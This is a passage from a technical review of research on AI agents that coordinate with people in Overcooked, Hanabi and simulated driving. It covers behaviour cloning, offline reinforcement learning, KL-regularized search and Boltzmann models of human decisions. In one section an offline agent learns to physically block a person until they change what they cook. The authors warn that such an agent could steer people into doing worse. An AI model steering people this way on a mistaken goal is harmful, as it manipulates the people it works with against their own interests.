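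They then train two networks separately. The first, the clone, predicts the player's action from the state and the caption vector. It is a diffusion model, so it starts with random noise and removes it in stages until an action remains. Some versions leave the caption blank in a tenth of the training examples so that the clone can also act without one. The second network learns to produce a plausible caption vector from the last several images of a game. During play, it draws a new vector at fixed intervals, and the clone acts on that vector until the next draw. The best intervals in Overcooked were between 50 and 200 time steps, long enough for a preference for one pot to last several trips. A designer can also type a description, which replaces the first vector and steers the clone toward the described behavior.

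Trivedi and colleagues trained MIMIC on the 2019 recordings for three of the kitchens and had it play 100 games with a human proxy. They compared it with a plain clone that used the same kind of diffusion network. Another version of MIMIC also received the other player's inner speech.

| Kitchen | Plain clone | MIMIC | MIMIC with both players' inner speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 116 | 152 | 148 |
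| Cramped Room, from images | 74 | 109 | 104 |
| Coordination Ring | 113 | 121 | 129 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 216 | 228 | 227 |

These clear gains in score don't necessarily mean that the imitation is more human. Trivedi and colleagues also measured the distance between each model's actions and the recorded ones. In Cramped Room, where the score rose most, the distance was 0.25 for MIMIC and 0.24 for the plain clone. In Asymmetric Advantages, it fell from 0.14 to 0.10. In Coordination Ring, it fell only for the version with both players' inner speech, from 0.08 to 0.03.

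Changing intentions don't seem to explain the gains either. Trivedi and colleagues interpreted the generated vectors by finding the closest caption from training. In their Cramped Room example, all four checks returned the same caption, which described grabbing onions quickly and putting speed before precision. Coordination Ring also had one caption throughout. In a task where a robot arm must line up two boxes, an agent given a random vector in place of the inner speech did better than the plain clone, though real captions worked much better still. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network any extra input. The reported scores are also for the best of several update intervals, which favors MIMIC somewhat.

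Trivedi and colleagues tested steering only on robot tasks. In the box task, GPT-4o rated how well the behavior matched the request at about 4 out of 5. If steering worked equally well in Overcooked, a designer could request a partner who only uses the top pot, or one who never serves, and fill a partner pool from a small set of recordings. Trivedi and colleagues suggest using MIMIC as a partner model but did not train a coordination agent with it.

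All the Overcooked partners in this test were proxies for human players. Yu and colleagues compared the paths of cloned and real players in three kitchens and found that the clones covered only part of what people do. A method can therefore do well with every proxy and still be unprepared for some people.

### Learning how people react, without a partner model

None of these models gives the coordination agent a partner that adapts to it as a person would, but the recordings show people adapting to each other. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) train the agent directly on the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning looks for the best actions using only a fixed set of past games. It needs no simulator or cloned partner, so the agent has no clone to exploit.

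The agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then always picks the action with the highest value. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training reduces

$$\Big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)^2+\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The first term makes the value of an action agree with the reward it earned plus the value of the state it led to. Used alone, this term can fail because the maximum can pick an action that nobody tried and whose value is greatly overestimated. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the values of all actions relative to the recorded one. It equals $-\log\big(e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}\big)$, which is the cloning loss for a policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{Q}$. This method, called conservative Q-learning, therefore optimizes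 for reward while favoring the actions people took.

It can also join pieces of different games into a strategy that no player used. Suppose a soup earns 40 points if the human partner delivers it. In one recording, a player gives up on plating and leaves a plate on the counter near the partner, but nothing comes of it. In another, a player notices a plate beside them, picks it up and delivers a soup 15 steps later. With $\gamma=0.99$, having a plate near the partner is worth about $40\times0.99^{15}\approx34$ points in the second game. The first game shows how to create that situation, so leaving the plate there gets nearly the same value. This works only if the network treats the two situations as similar. Hong and colleagues encourage this by using the same 64 features as the 2019 clones, which mostly give relative positions.

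The training data included 20 human-human games of 1,200 time steps each, played under the normal rules. In five more games, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other player didn't know about it. The rewards in these games were then recalculated for two new tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages, soups delivered by the human counted double, and in Forced Coordination, soups made only of tomatoes counted double.

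Ten people played with each agent, for 30 one-minute games per kitchen and method. The offline agent scored higher than a plain clone, a clone of the ten best recordings and FCP, in both the normal game and the new tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages it left a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients, and in one game the person dropped an onion to plate the soup. Hong and colleagues found the separate moves in the recordings, but never the whole maneuver. They also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100. This is weak evidence of influence, because every game starts with empty pots and the first soup takes a while with any partner.

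In a second experiment, which tests influence more convincingly, the agent also estimates the partner's current strategy as a latent variable $z$, a vector of eight numbers. A network computes $z$ from the last four states and is trained so that $z$ helps predict the partner's next action. A penalty keeps $z$ close to its previous value, so the estimated strategy changes gradually. The agent's values now depend on $z$ too, written $Q(s,a,z)$. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games in each of two kitchens where tomato soups counted double and only one player knew it.

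With the same ten people, this agent beat plain cloning, offline learning without memory, and a version that received the same history but had no separate training for $z$. The agent learned to stand between the person and the onions until the person went for tomatoes, then return to its own work. When Hong and colleagues replaced the person with a script that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same, so the agent's advantage came from changing what people did rather than from cooking better.

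This is the strongest argument so far for training on recorded human play. An agent can learn to cope with many situations from random noise or a pool of self-play agents, but it won't learn from either that a person will pick up a plate left within reach. But ten participants are few, and the comparison lacks an agent trained with a clone, so it can't separate the benefit of offline learning from the benefit of having human data at all. The agent also needs the recordings to contain the right pieces of play, and without a simulator it can't practice in states that they miss.

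Hong and colleagues also warn that an agent with wrong information about the task, or about what people want, could steer them into doing worse. For example, the same agent would block a person who heads for the onions because a customer has ordered onion soup.

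## Keeping the trained agent close to human play

The offline agent of Hong and colleagues favored actions that people had taken, but had no simulator to practice in. Human regularization combines that preference with a simulator. The agent searches or learns by trial and error as usual, but is penalized for departing from the anchor policy. The penalty discourages the agent from exploiting a cloned partner, and in self-play it also keeps the play of the agent's copy roughly human.

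### The price of an unusual action

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a version of this idea called piKL. Let $Q(a)$ be the score the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now, and $\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)$ the probability that the anchor policy takes it. The agent chooses its own probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)}.$$

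The first sum is the expected score. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the agent copies the anchor and grows as the agent favors actions that the anchor rarely takes. The regularization weight $\lambda$ converts this distance into points. At the maximum, $Q(a)-\lambda\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)\big)$ has the same value for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the piKL rule:

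$$P(a)\propto\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose people take action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and the agent estimates that A is worth 10 points and B 11. With $\lambda=10$, the agent takes B 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With $\lambda=1$ it takes B 40% of the time, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it does so 65% of the time.

In a cooperative game, no opponent can take advantage of predictable play, so the agent doesn't need to randomize. A greedy version picks the action with the highest $Q(a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{anc}}(a)$, which penalizes actions that people rarely take. At $\lambda=0.5$, an action that people take a hundredth as often as the usual one must be worth 2.3 points more to be chosen. In the example, the greedy version switches from A to B when $\lambda$ falls below $1/\log 4$, or about 0.72.

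The agent can always avoid the penalty by copying the anchor, so its penalty never exceeds the points it gains by deviating. If scores can differ by at most $D$ points, the KL divergence therefore can't exceed $D/\lambda$. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar limit for players who learn over many rounds. The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on how a game keeps score, so its values are not comparable between games with different scoring.

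A mild penalty often does no harm, and the search can make the imitation more accurate. In chess, a clone of players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a search that stayed close to the clone raised this to 54.3%. Strong players look ahead, so a model that also looks ahead can resemble them more closely.

Most of the evidence on cooperation comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and try to play five colors in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. Hints about a partner's cards use up a limited supply of tokens, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Jacob and colleagues cloned players from an online platform and added search with various values of $\lambda$. These are the results when both players used the greedy version:

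| λ | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (search without an anchor) | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 |

The weak score at $\lambda=0$ is a small example of the coordination problem. Each searching player assumes that its partner follows the clone. Without an anchor, the team scored 22.78 when only one player searched and this assumption was correct, but 19.98 when both searched and each was wrong about the other. At $\lambda=0.5$, adding the second searching player raised the score from 23.07 to 23.72, because both players stayed close to the clone's play.

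### Three steps for Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the piKL rule into a full training method and tested it with people. They began with a clone trained on about 240,000 online games.

A clone is often weaker than the people it imitates, so Hu and colleagues first built a better human model. At each turn, a search program samples hands that the player might be holding, tries every legal action, and lets the current human model finish the game. The average final score for each action $a$ is $Q(a)$, which the program uses in the piKL rule with the clone as the anchor. To imitate players of different skill, it draws a separate $\lambda$ for each player from bell curves centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10. A low $\lambda$ produces a strong player, while a high one keeps the player closer to typical human play. Hu and colleagues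 generated 250,000 games this way in 42 hours on 500 graphics processors, then trained a new network to imitate them. The network receives the center of the curve as an extra input, so it can play at any of the four levels.

This model scored 21.81 at the weakest level and 22.66 at the strongest when paired with a copy of itself, compared with 19.72 for the clone. The recorded human games averaged 15.88. The four levels therefore cover a narrow range, and even the weakest scores much higher than the average human game.

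The next step trains the coordination agent as a best response to this model, which plays at a random level in each game. The agent learns action values by Q-learning, as the offline agent did, but the anchor changes one part of the update:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a'),\qquad a'=\arg\max_a\big[Q(s_{t+1},a)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid s_{t+1})\big].$$

$s_t$ stands for everything the player has seen so far. The anchor influences which action $a'$ the agent expects to take next, but the update doesn't subtract the penalty from the value, so $Q$ still estimates real points. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. At that weight, the agent will choose an action that people take a hundredth as often as another if its estimated value is more than 0.46 points higher, so the anchor mostly affects choices between actions with nearly equal values.

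In the last step, the agent also searches before each move in a real game. The anchor is now the agent's own trained policy, and $\lambda$ is 2, so the search overrides the policy only when the estimated gain is large. This is meant to prevent disasters when a human partner does something that never came up in training. A network can choose an arbitrarily bad move in such a situation, but simulating a few turns often reveals the mistake.

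### The two studies with people

In the first study, 56 testers each played three games in random order: one with the three-step agent, one with a plain best response to the original clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Usernames hid which partner was which, and the programs paused before moving so that testers couldn't identify them by their speed.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the three-step agent |
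|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The three-step agent's overall lead on the plain best response is 0.45 points, which could easily be chance because each average has a standard error of about 1.3. Even its lead of 2.6 points on the human experts is only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the games are independent.

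The scores by skill level suggest why the human experts came last overall. They did very well with other experts, who know the same conventions from the same online forums, but badly with beginners, who don't know them. The agents learned from a website that experts rarely use, so the agents' conventions probably suit ordinary players better. The three-step agent did better than the plain best response with experts but slightly worse with beginners and intermediate players. Its human model included no weak players, which could explain this pattern, but the groups are too small to be sure.

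Hu and colleagues suspected that their method would help most with strong partners, so they invited experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. Over 113 games, the three-step agent averaged 22.23 points, compared with 21.21 over 111 games for the plain best response (p = 0.097). It also reached the maximum score in 32% of games, compared with 23% (p = 0.058).

These p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. They match what the published averages and standard errors give for a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, to 0.19 and 0.12. The test also seems to treat every game as a separate observation, though many came from the same few players, so the method's advantage over a plain best response is not statistically established. Hu and colleagues also lacked the resources to test the three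 steps separately, so any advantage could come from the better human model, the regularized training or the search.

### Adding the penalty to self-play

A simpler approach adds the penalty to ordinary self-play, with no separate partner model and no search. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, did this for driving by minimizing

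$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{anc}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss. In this formula $\lambda$ is a share between 0 and 1, so its values are not comparable with those in piKL.

The KL divergence can also be computed in the other direction, averaging over the anchor's actions instead of the agent's. This version mainly penalizes the agent for neglecting things people do. If people take A 80% of the time and B 20%, an agent that always takes A gets an infinite penalty, compared with 0.22 under piKL. If the agent instead spends half its time on an action that people never take, and otherwise copies them, the penalty is $\log 2$, or 0.69, compared with infinity under piKL. In principle, piKL therefore discourages strange conventions more strongly. But networks never give an action a probability of exactly zero, so the penalties are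 finite in practice, and Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in their experiments.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, applied the same loss to Hanabi. Their main aim was to build good human proxies for testing other agents. They started PPO from the weights of a clone and trained eight versions that differed only in $\lambda$. Each version then played 5,000 games with itself and predicted the moves in held-out human games:

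| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games lost with zero points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of the moves and averaged 19.53 points when paired with a copy of itself. The best average, 23.42, came from $\lambda=0.13$. With $\lambda$ at 0 or 0.01, agents also scored well with copies of themselves but did poorly with the clone, even though their training had started from its weights. Evidently, long self-play training erases the human play an agent starts with unless something keeps the agent close to it.

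The method did much worse with less data. Dizdarević and colleagues trained several agents on 1,000 recorded games for each of the two-player and three-player versions, and tested them with proxies trained on about 101,000 two-player games and 47,000 three-player games.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
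| FCP (no human data) | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| PPO with the penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play PPO (no human data) | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

In the two-player game, off-belief learning, which trains agents without letting them rely on arbitrary conventions, beat every method that used the 1,000 games. The penalized agent also lost to a best response trained with a clone of the same players, although the proxies came from the same penalized training and should have favored it. The likely cause is the anchor, which predicted 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for clones trained on the full dataset. A best response can learn to work around a weak partner's mistakes, while the penalty encourages an agent to copy them. However, the two agents used different kinds of network, which may explain part of the gap, and the penalized agent did better in the three-player game. All the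 partners were proxies, so how people would rank these agents is unknown.

### Regularized drivers

Cornelisse and Vinitsky produced a useful anchor for driving from just thirty minutes of human data. They took 200 nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, cloned the recorded drivers, and trained agents by self-play with $\lambda=0.06$. The agents earned a reward only for reaching a destination, and a car that collided or left the road was removed from the scene.

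The researchers couldn't test the agents on the road with real drivers, so they had one agent drive among cars that repeated their recorded movements. In 10,000 new scenes, agents trained without the penalty collided 27.3% of the time, and regularized agents 14.7%. The clone collided about as often, at 14.4%, but reached its destination in only 44% of cases, compared with 76% for the regularized agents. The recordings were also imperfect examples, since replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. In the training scenes, regularized agents driving among copies of themselves left the road in only about 4% of cases, so reinforcement learning corrected much of what was wrong with the clone.

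Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator, 20 billion steps of self-play and varying amounts of human driving. These are the results among recorded cars, in percent:

| Human driving used for the anchor | All collisions | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
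| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Regularizing the agent with thirty minutes of human driving data removed two-thirds of the collisions it caused, and more data hardly helped. The remaining collisions were also less violent, and 2% of them involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about 23% for unregularized agents. However, regularized agents left the road about twice as often. Training also used human data beyond those thirty minutes, because every self-play scene took its starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

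It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from following human conventions. Unregularized agents drove as fast as they could because later rewards are worth less. They finished a scene in 38 time steps on average, while regularized agents took 64, kept more distance and gave way at intersections. A hand-written penalty for speeding might therefore achieve some of the same effect. But Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to avoid designing such rules, and they note that an earlier system needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally.

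Replayed cars also don't brake or swerve in response to the agent, so they can hit a cautious driver from behind. Tests with them can't show whether a person would understand what the agent is about to do. Agents trained among replayed cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of these tests, fewer than the regularized self-play agents, but did worse among copies of themselves, which do react. A low collision rate among replayed cars may therefore partly come from training with them.

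### A language model in place of the clone

The anchor can be a language model instead of a clone trained on recorded games. In InstructRL, the method Hu and Sadigh (2023) introduced in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, the language model receives a written instruction, which lets a designer choose the convention the agent learns.

In Hanabi, for example, players can agree that a hint about color means "play this card" and a hint about rank means "keep it", or the reverse. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. For every combination of the partner's last move and a possible reply, they asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply. Approved replies received a higher probability than rejected ones. The agent then learned with the modified Q-learning update from the three-step method, using these probabilities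 as the anchor. Because the answers were only yes or no, the anchor added the same fixed bonus to every approved reply. The language model never saw the full state of the game, so the agent still had to learn good play from the score.

This was enough to determine the convention. Agents followed whichever instruction they had trained with, and scored about 23.8 to 23.9 when playing with copies of themselves, almost the same as ordinary Q-learning. The GPT-3.5 queries cost about $200 in total.

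Ten people then played one game with each of three agents:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost with zero points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| InstructRL, player not shown the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructRL, player shown the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Telling people which convention the agent followed made it a better partner, while the anchor alone did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from teams losing fewer games. In the games they didn't lose, teams averaged 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8 points. Showing people the instruction amounts to an agreement before the game, which zero-shot coordination rules out. Where such an agreement is possible, it takes far less work than recording thousands of games. InstructRL makes it possible by producing an agent whose convention can be explained in a few sentences.

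### Would this work in Overcooked?

A literature search found no direct test of anchor regularization in Overcooked. The closest work is the offline agent of Hong and colleagues, which had no separate anchor. The case for using the method in Overcooked therefore relies on results from card games and simulated traffic.

The amount of data is not an obvious obstacle, since the 2019 clones learned from about 24 minutes of play per kitchen, close to the half hour that sufficed for driving. But the driving reward left out most of what matters, such as a sensible speed and distance, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky say they also relied on imitation to fill in these missing parts. In Overcooked, the score already measures everything the team should achieve, so an anchor to human play could help only by making the agent's habits fit those of its partner.

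The clones themselves are a bigger worry. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), Overcooked clones trained on little data stay in one place most of the time. Suppose a clone does nothing with probability 0.9 and takes each of the other five actions with probability 0.02. A greedy agent will then move only if moving is worth at least $\lambda\log 45$, or $3.8\lambda$, more than waiting. Waiting for one time step delays a soup worth 20 points, which reduces its value by about 0.2 points with $\gamma=0.99$. With $\lambda$ above roughly 0.05, the agent would stand still along with the clone. With a smaller $\lambda$, the penalty for an action a hundredth as common as another is at most 0.23 points, about what the agent loses by waiting one step, so it would do little to prevent strange routines. Some researchers have removed waiting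 from their clones' predictions. That would help here, but it makes the anchor less like real players, who wait a lot.

Hanabi also suits the method because a single hint can have a conventional meaning, and the anchor can indicate which hint people would give. In Overcooked, by contrast, a habit such as always walking clockwise extends over dozens of steps. A clone blends players with opposite habits, so the agent can't learn from its penalty which way a particular partner will go. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the anchor to each person over repeated games, but that wouldn't help with a stranger.

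InstructRL would also need changes to work in Overcooked. It uses a language model to evaluate actions that are easy to describe, such as playing a card, but "move left" gives little information about a plan. The language model would probably have to evaluate whole tasks, such as fetching a dish, and the agent would learn the individual steps through reinforcement learning.

Finally, an anchor is only useful in situations the recordings cover. If they include no games with plates on several counters, the clutter with which Gessler and colleagues stalled trained agents, the clone's actions there will be unreliable, and the penalty would pull the agent toward them. Searching during play, as in the last step of the Hanabi method, might help, since a short simulation would show that no soup is coming. But that search also relies on a model of the partner, and Carroll and colleagues' planner,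 which used a clone as that model, often got stuck in loops.

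## Modelling people as consistent but imperfect decision-makers

A clone's predictions are unreliable in any state missing from its recordings. Researchers can instead build a partner model on the assumption that people want to make soup and are fairly good at it. Such a model needs no recordings and gives a prediction for every state, including a kitchen with plates all over the counters. The hard part is describing people's errors, which can be random, like pressing the wrong key, or systematic, like always walking the long way round. Both kinds may reduce the team's score by the same amount, but a partner can learn to anticipate the systematic ones.

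### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, treats all errors as random. It makes better behavior more probable without assuming that people always find the best. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, here the full sequence of states and actions in a game. Its probability grows with the exponential of its return, the total reward it earns:

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

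The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. Suppose one route is worth 10 points and another 9. With $\beta=0$ the person picks each route equally often, with $\beta=1$ they take the better one 73% of the time, and with $\beta=10$ they almost never take the worse one. When applied to single actions, the model is the piKL rule with $\beta=1/\lambda$ and an anchor that makes all actions equally likely. The model is also common outside games. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard assumption for inferring what people want from their choices between an AI model's outputs.

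Under this model, a person's past actions are useless for predicting the next one. To see why, split the return of a trajectory at time $t$ into the part already earned, $G_{\text{past}}$, and the part still to come, $G_{\text{future}}$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability that the person now takes action $a$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_{\text{past}}}\sum_{\text{futures starting with }a}e^{\beta G_{\text{future}}}}{e^{\beta G_{\text{past}}}\sum_{\text{all futures}}e^{\beta G_{\text{future}}}}.$$

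The past cancels, and what remains depends only on the current state. (This version assumes that the environment has no randomness, but the result holds without that assumption.)

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a commuter who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the shorter route is worth 10 points, the longer one is worth 9, and $\beta=1$, the Boltzmann model treats the four choices as independent mistakes with a combined probability of about 0.5%. On the fifth day, it still gives the shorter route a 73% chance. A behavior clone without memory also can't use the first four days to predict the fifth.

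### Choosing a policy instead of a trajectory

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies:

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. In effect, each person draws one policy at the start and keeps it. Good policies are more common than bad ones, but a person with a mediocre policy is mediocre in the same way every time.

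The distribution serves as a prior, and Bayes' rule updates it as the person plays. After $t-1$ observed actions, the probability of a policy is

$$p(\pi\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\propto\exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

The prediction for the next action is the average of $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all policies, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the only two policies are a habit of going left around an obstacle, with a return of 10, and a habit of going right, with a return of 9. People follow their habit 90% of the time, and $\beta=1$. The right-hand habit starts with a probability of $e^9/(e^9+e^{10})\approx0.27$, so a new person goes right with probability $0.27\times0.9+0.73\times0.1\approx0.32$. Each time the person goes right, the odds of the right-hand habit increase ninefold, because it makes that move nine times more likely than the left-hand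 habit does.

| Observed so far | Probability of the right-hand habit | Predicted chance of going right next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Right once | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Right twice | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Two observations are enough to reverse the prediction, even though the model still rates going left as the better habit.

By the same arithmetic, a model that assumes people never change is slow to adapt when they do. If someone goes right 20 times and then switches for good, they must go left 20 times before the model again gives left the higher probability. A fixed policy also cannot represent people who learn during a game, as Carroll and colleagues thought their participants did.

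### Computing the distribution

An Overcooked kitchen allows too many policies to list, since each policy assigns a probability to each of six actions in every possible state. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network $f_\theta(s,z)$ that takes the state $s$ and a latent variable $z$ and outputs action probabilities. In Overcooked, $z$ consists of 1,000 numbers drawn from normal distributions. Keeping $z$ fixed for a whole game gives one consistent player, and drawing a new $z$ gives another. Later methods learn a similar vector from recorded games, but this network is trained without them.

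Let $q_\theta$ be the distribution of policies that the network produces. Making its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy distribution as small as possible is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q_\theta}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big]+\mathcal{H}(q_\theta).$$

PPO can increase the first term, the return. With that term alone, the network could ignore $z$ and play the same good policy every time. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ prevents this by rewarding a wide spread of policies, but nobody can compute it directly in so many dimensions.

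Laidlaw and Dragan get around this by measuring how far $q_\theta$ is from a base distribution of random policies. Apart from a constant, the entropy equals minus the KL divergence between the two. A second network, the discriminator, estimates that divergence. It receives a sample of ten states and the action a policy took in each, and learns to give high scores to policies from $f_\theta$ and low scores to policies from the base distribution. A perfectly trained discriminator would give policy $\pi$ the score

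$$d(\pi)=\log\frac{q_\theta(\pi)}{p_{\text{base}}(\pi)},$$

whose average over the network's policies is exactly the KL divergence. The objective becomes $\mathbb{E}[\beta J(\pi)-d(\pi)]$, so each simulated player should score well while remaining hard to distinguish from a random one. Ten actions are a small sample of how someone plays, but longer samples made training unstable because the discriminator could tell the policies apart too easily.

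The base distribution also determines how consistent the simulated people are. In each state, it draws the six action probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly use $\alpha=0.2$, which tends to put most of the probability on one or two actions. A random player drawn this way who returns to an earlier state repeats the previous action about 55% of the time. This falls to 29% with $\alpha=1$, and to 17% for a player who always chooses evenly among the six actions. The method therefore encourages players who differ from one another rather than players who each act at random, while MEP's diversity bonus can't distinguish between the two.

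However, the base distribution draws each state's probabilities separately, so under it, someone who walks clockwise past the pots is no more likely to walk clockwise past the onions. Links between habits have to come from the return, because some habits work well only together, or from the network, which tends to give similar outputs for similar states.

Both chefs also share the same $z$ while the network trains. $J(\pi)$ is therefore the score of two identical players, and a habit counts as good if it works well when both players have it. The simulated players are like those in an FCP or MEP pool in this respect, although Laidlaw and Dragan's pool is in effect infinite. Laidlaw and Dragan set $\beta$ to 10 because lower values produced players who scored almost nothing. They thus chose the most erratic players who could still make soup, and did not fit $\beta$ to real play. Training ran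 for 50 million time steps in each kitchen.

The remaining step is to infer a person's policy during a game. Laidlaw and Dragan first tried to estimate $z$ explicitly, updating an average and a spread for each of its 1,000 numbers after every action. This was slow and couldn't represent a belief with two peaks, such as that the person has either a strong left-hand habit or a strong right-hand one.

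For their better method, they drew 50,000 simulated players, recorded one game from each, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict every next action from the current state and everything before it. The transformer doesn't estimate $z$ explicitly, but each player kept the same $z$ throughout, so it can predict well only by inferring the player's habits from earlier moves. With enough training, its predictions should approach those of Bayes' rule.

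### Predicting real players

A simple test used simulated people who repeatedly walk around an obstacle to pick apples and carry them back to a basket. Some always went the same way around, while others chose at random on each trip. The new model predicted the consistent ones especially well, as expected. It even predicted the random ones better than Boltzmann rationality did, because they too walked directly to their destination, while Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to a sudden turn back.

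In the main test, each model predicted a real player's next action at every time step, using recordings that Carroll and colleagues had held out from Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Neither a self-play agent nor a Boltzmann-rational model did better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution with the transformer predicted actions almost as well as a behavioral clone, although it had no human training data and learned about each player only from the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes.

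The clone is a modest baseline, though. Laidlaw and Dragan stress how much less human data their method needs, but it needed only about 24 fewer minutes of recorded play per kitchen. A clone trained on hundreds of games might predict much better, and this comparison can't show by how much.

A larger problem is that a model can score well mostly by predicting that people will wait, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. Laidlaw and Dragan checked this by training another transformer on players drawn from the base distribution, who were not trying to make soup. It predicted about as well as the clone and the full model, largely because it consistently predicted waiting. The assumption that people are trying to score therefore added little on the main measure.

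When waiting is left out of both the recordings and the predictions, the model without a reward did badly, and Boltzmann rationality did better than before but still worse than the clone and the policy distribution. This is better evidence that both parts of the idea matter, since good predictions of what people do when they aren't waiting required both their goal and their habits. The clone still picked the right action slightly more often than the policy distribution. In each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan also show a player who returns to the same state several times and makes the same poor move each time. The policy distribution adapts to the habit, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting the wrong action.

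Another alternative that used no earlier human data was to start with an untrained clone and update it after every move of the current game. This generally did worse than the policy distribution, which has learned the game beforehand and only has to infer how this player differs from others.

### As a training partner

To train a coordination agent, Laidlaw and Dragan drew a new simulated player for every game and used PPO to find a best response to the whole range of players. They compared this agent with one trained the same way but with the Boltzmann-rational model, which is a single fixed policy. They also tested a self-play agent, a plain clone, and an agent trained with that clone. Each agent played 2,000 games per kitchen with a human proxy.

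The agent trained with the policy distribution scored higher than the one trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. It scored close to the agent trained with the clone, but did not beat it in Forced Coordination. As in the 2019 simulation, testing with the proxy probably gave an advantage to the agent that had trained with a clone.

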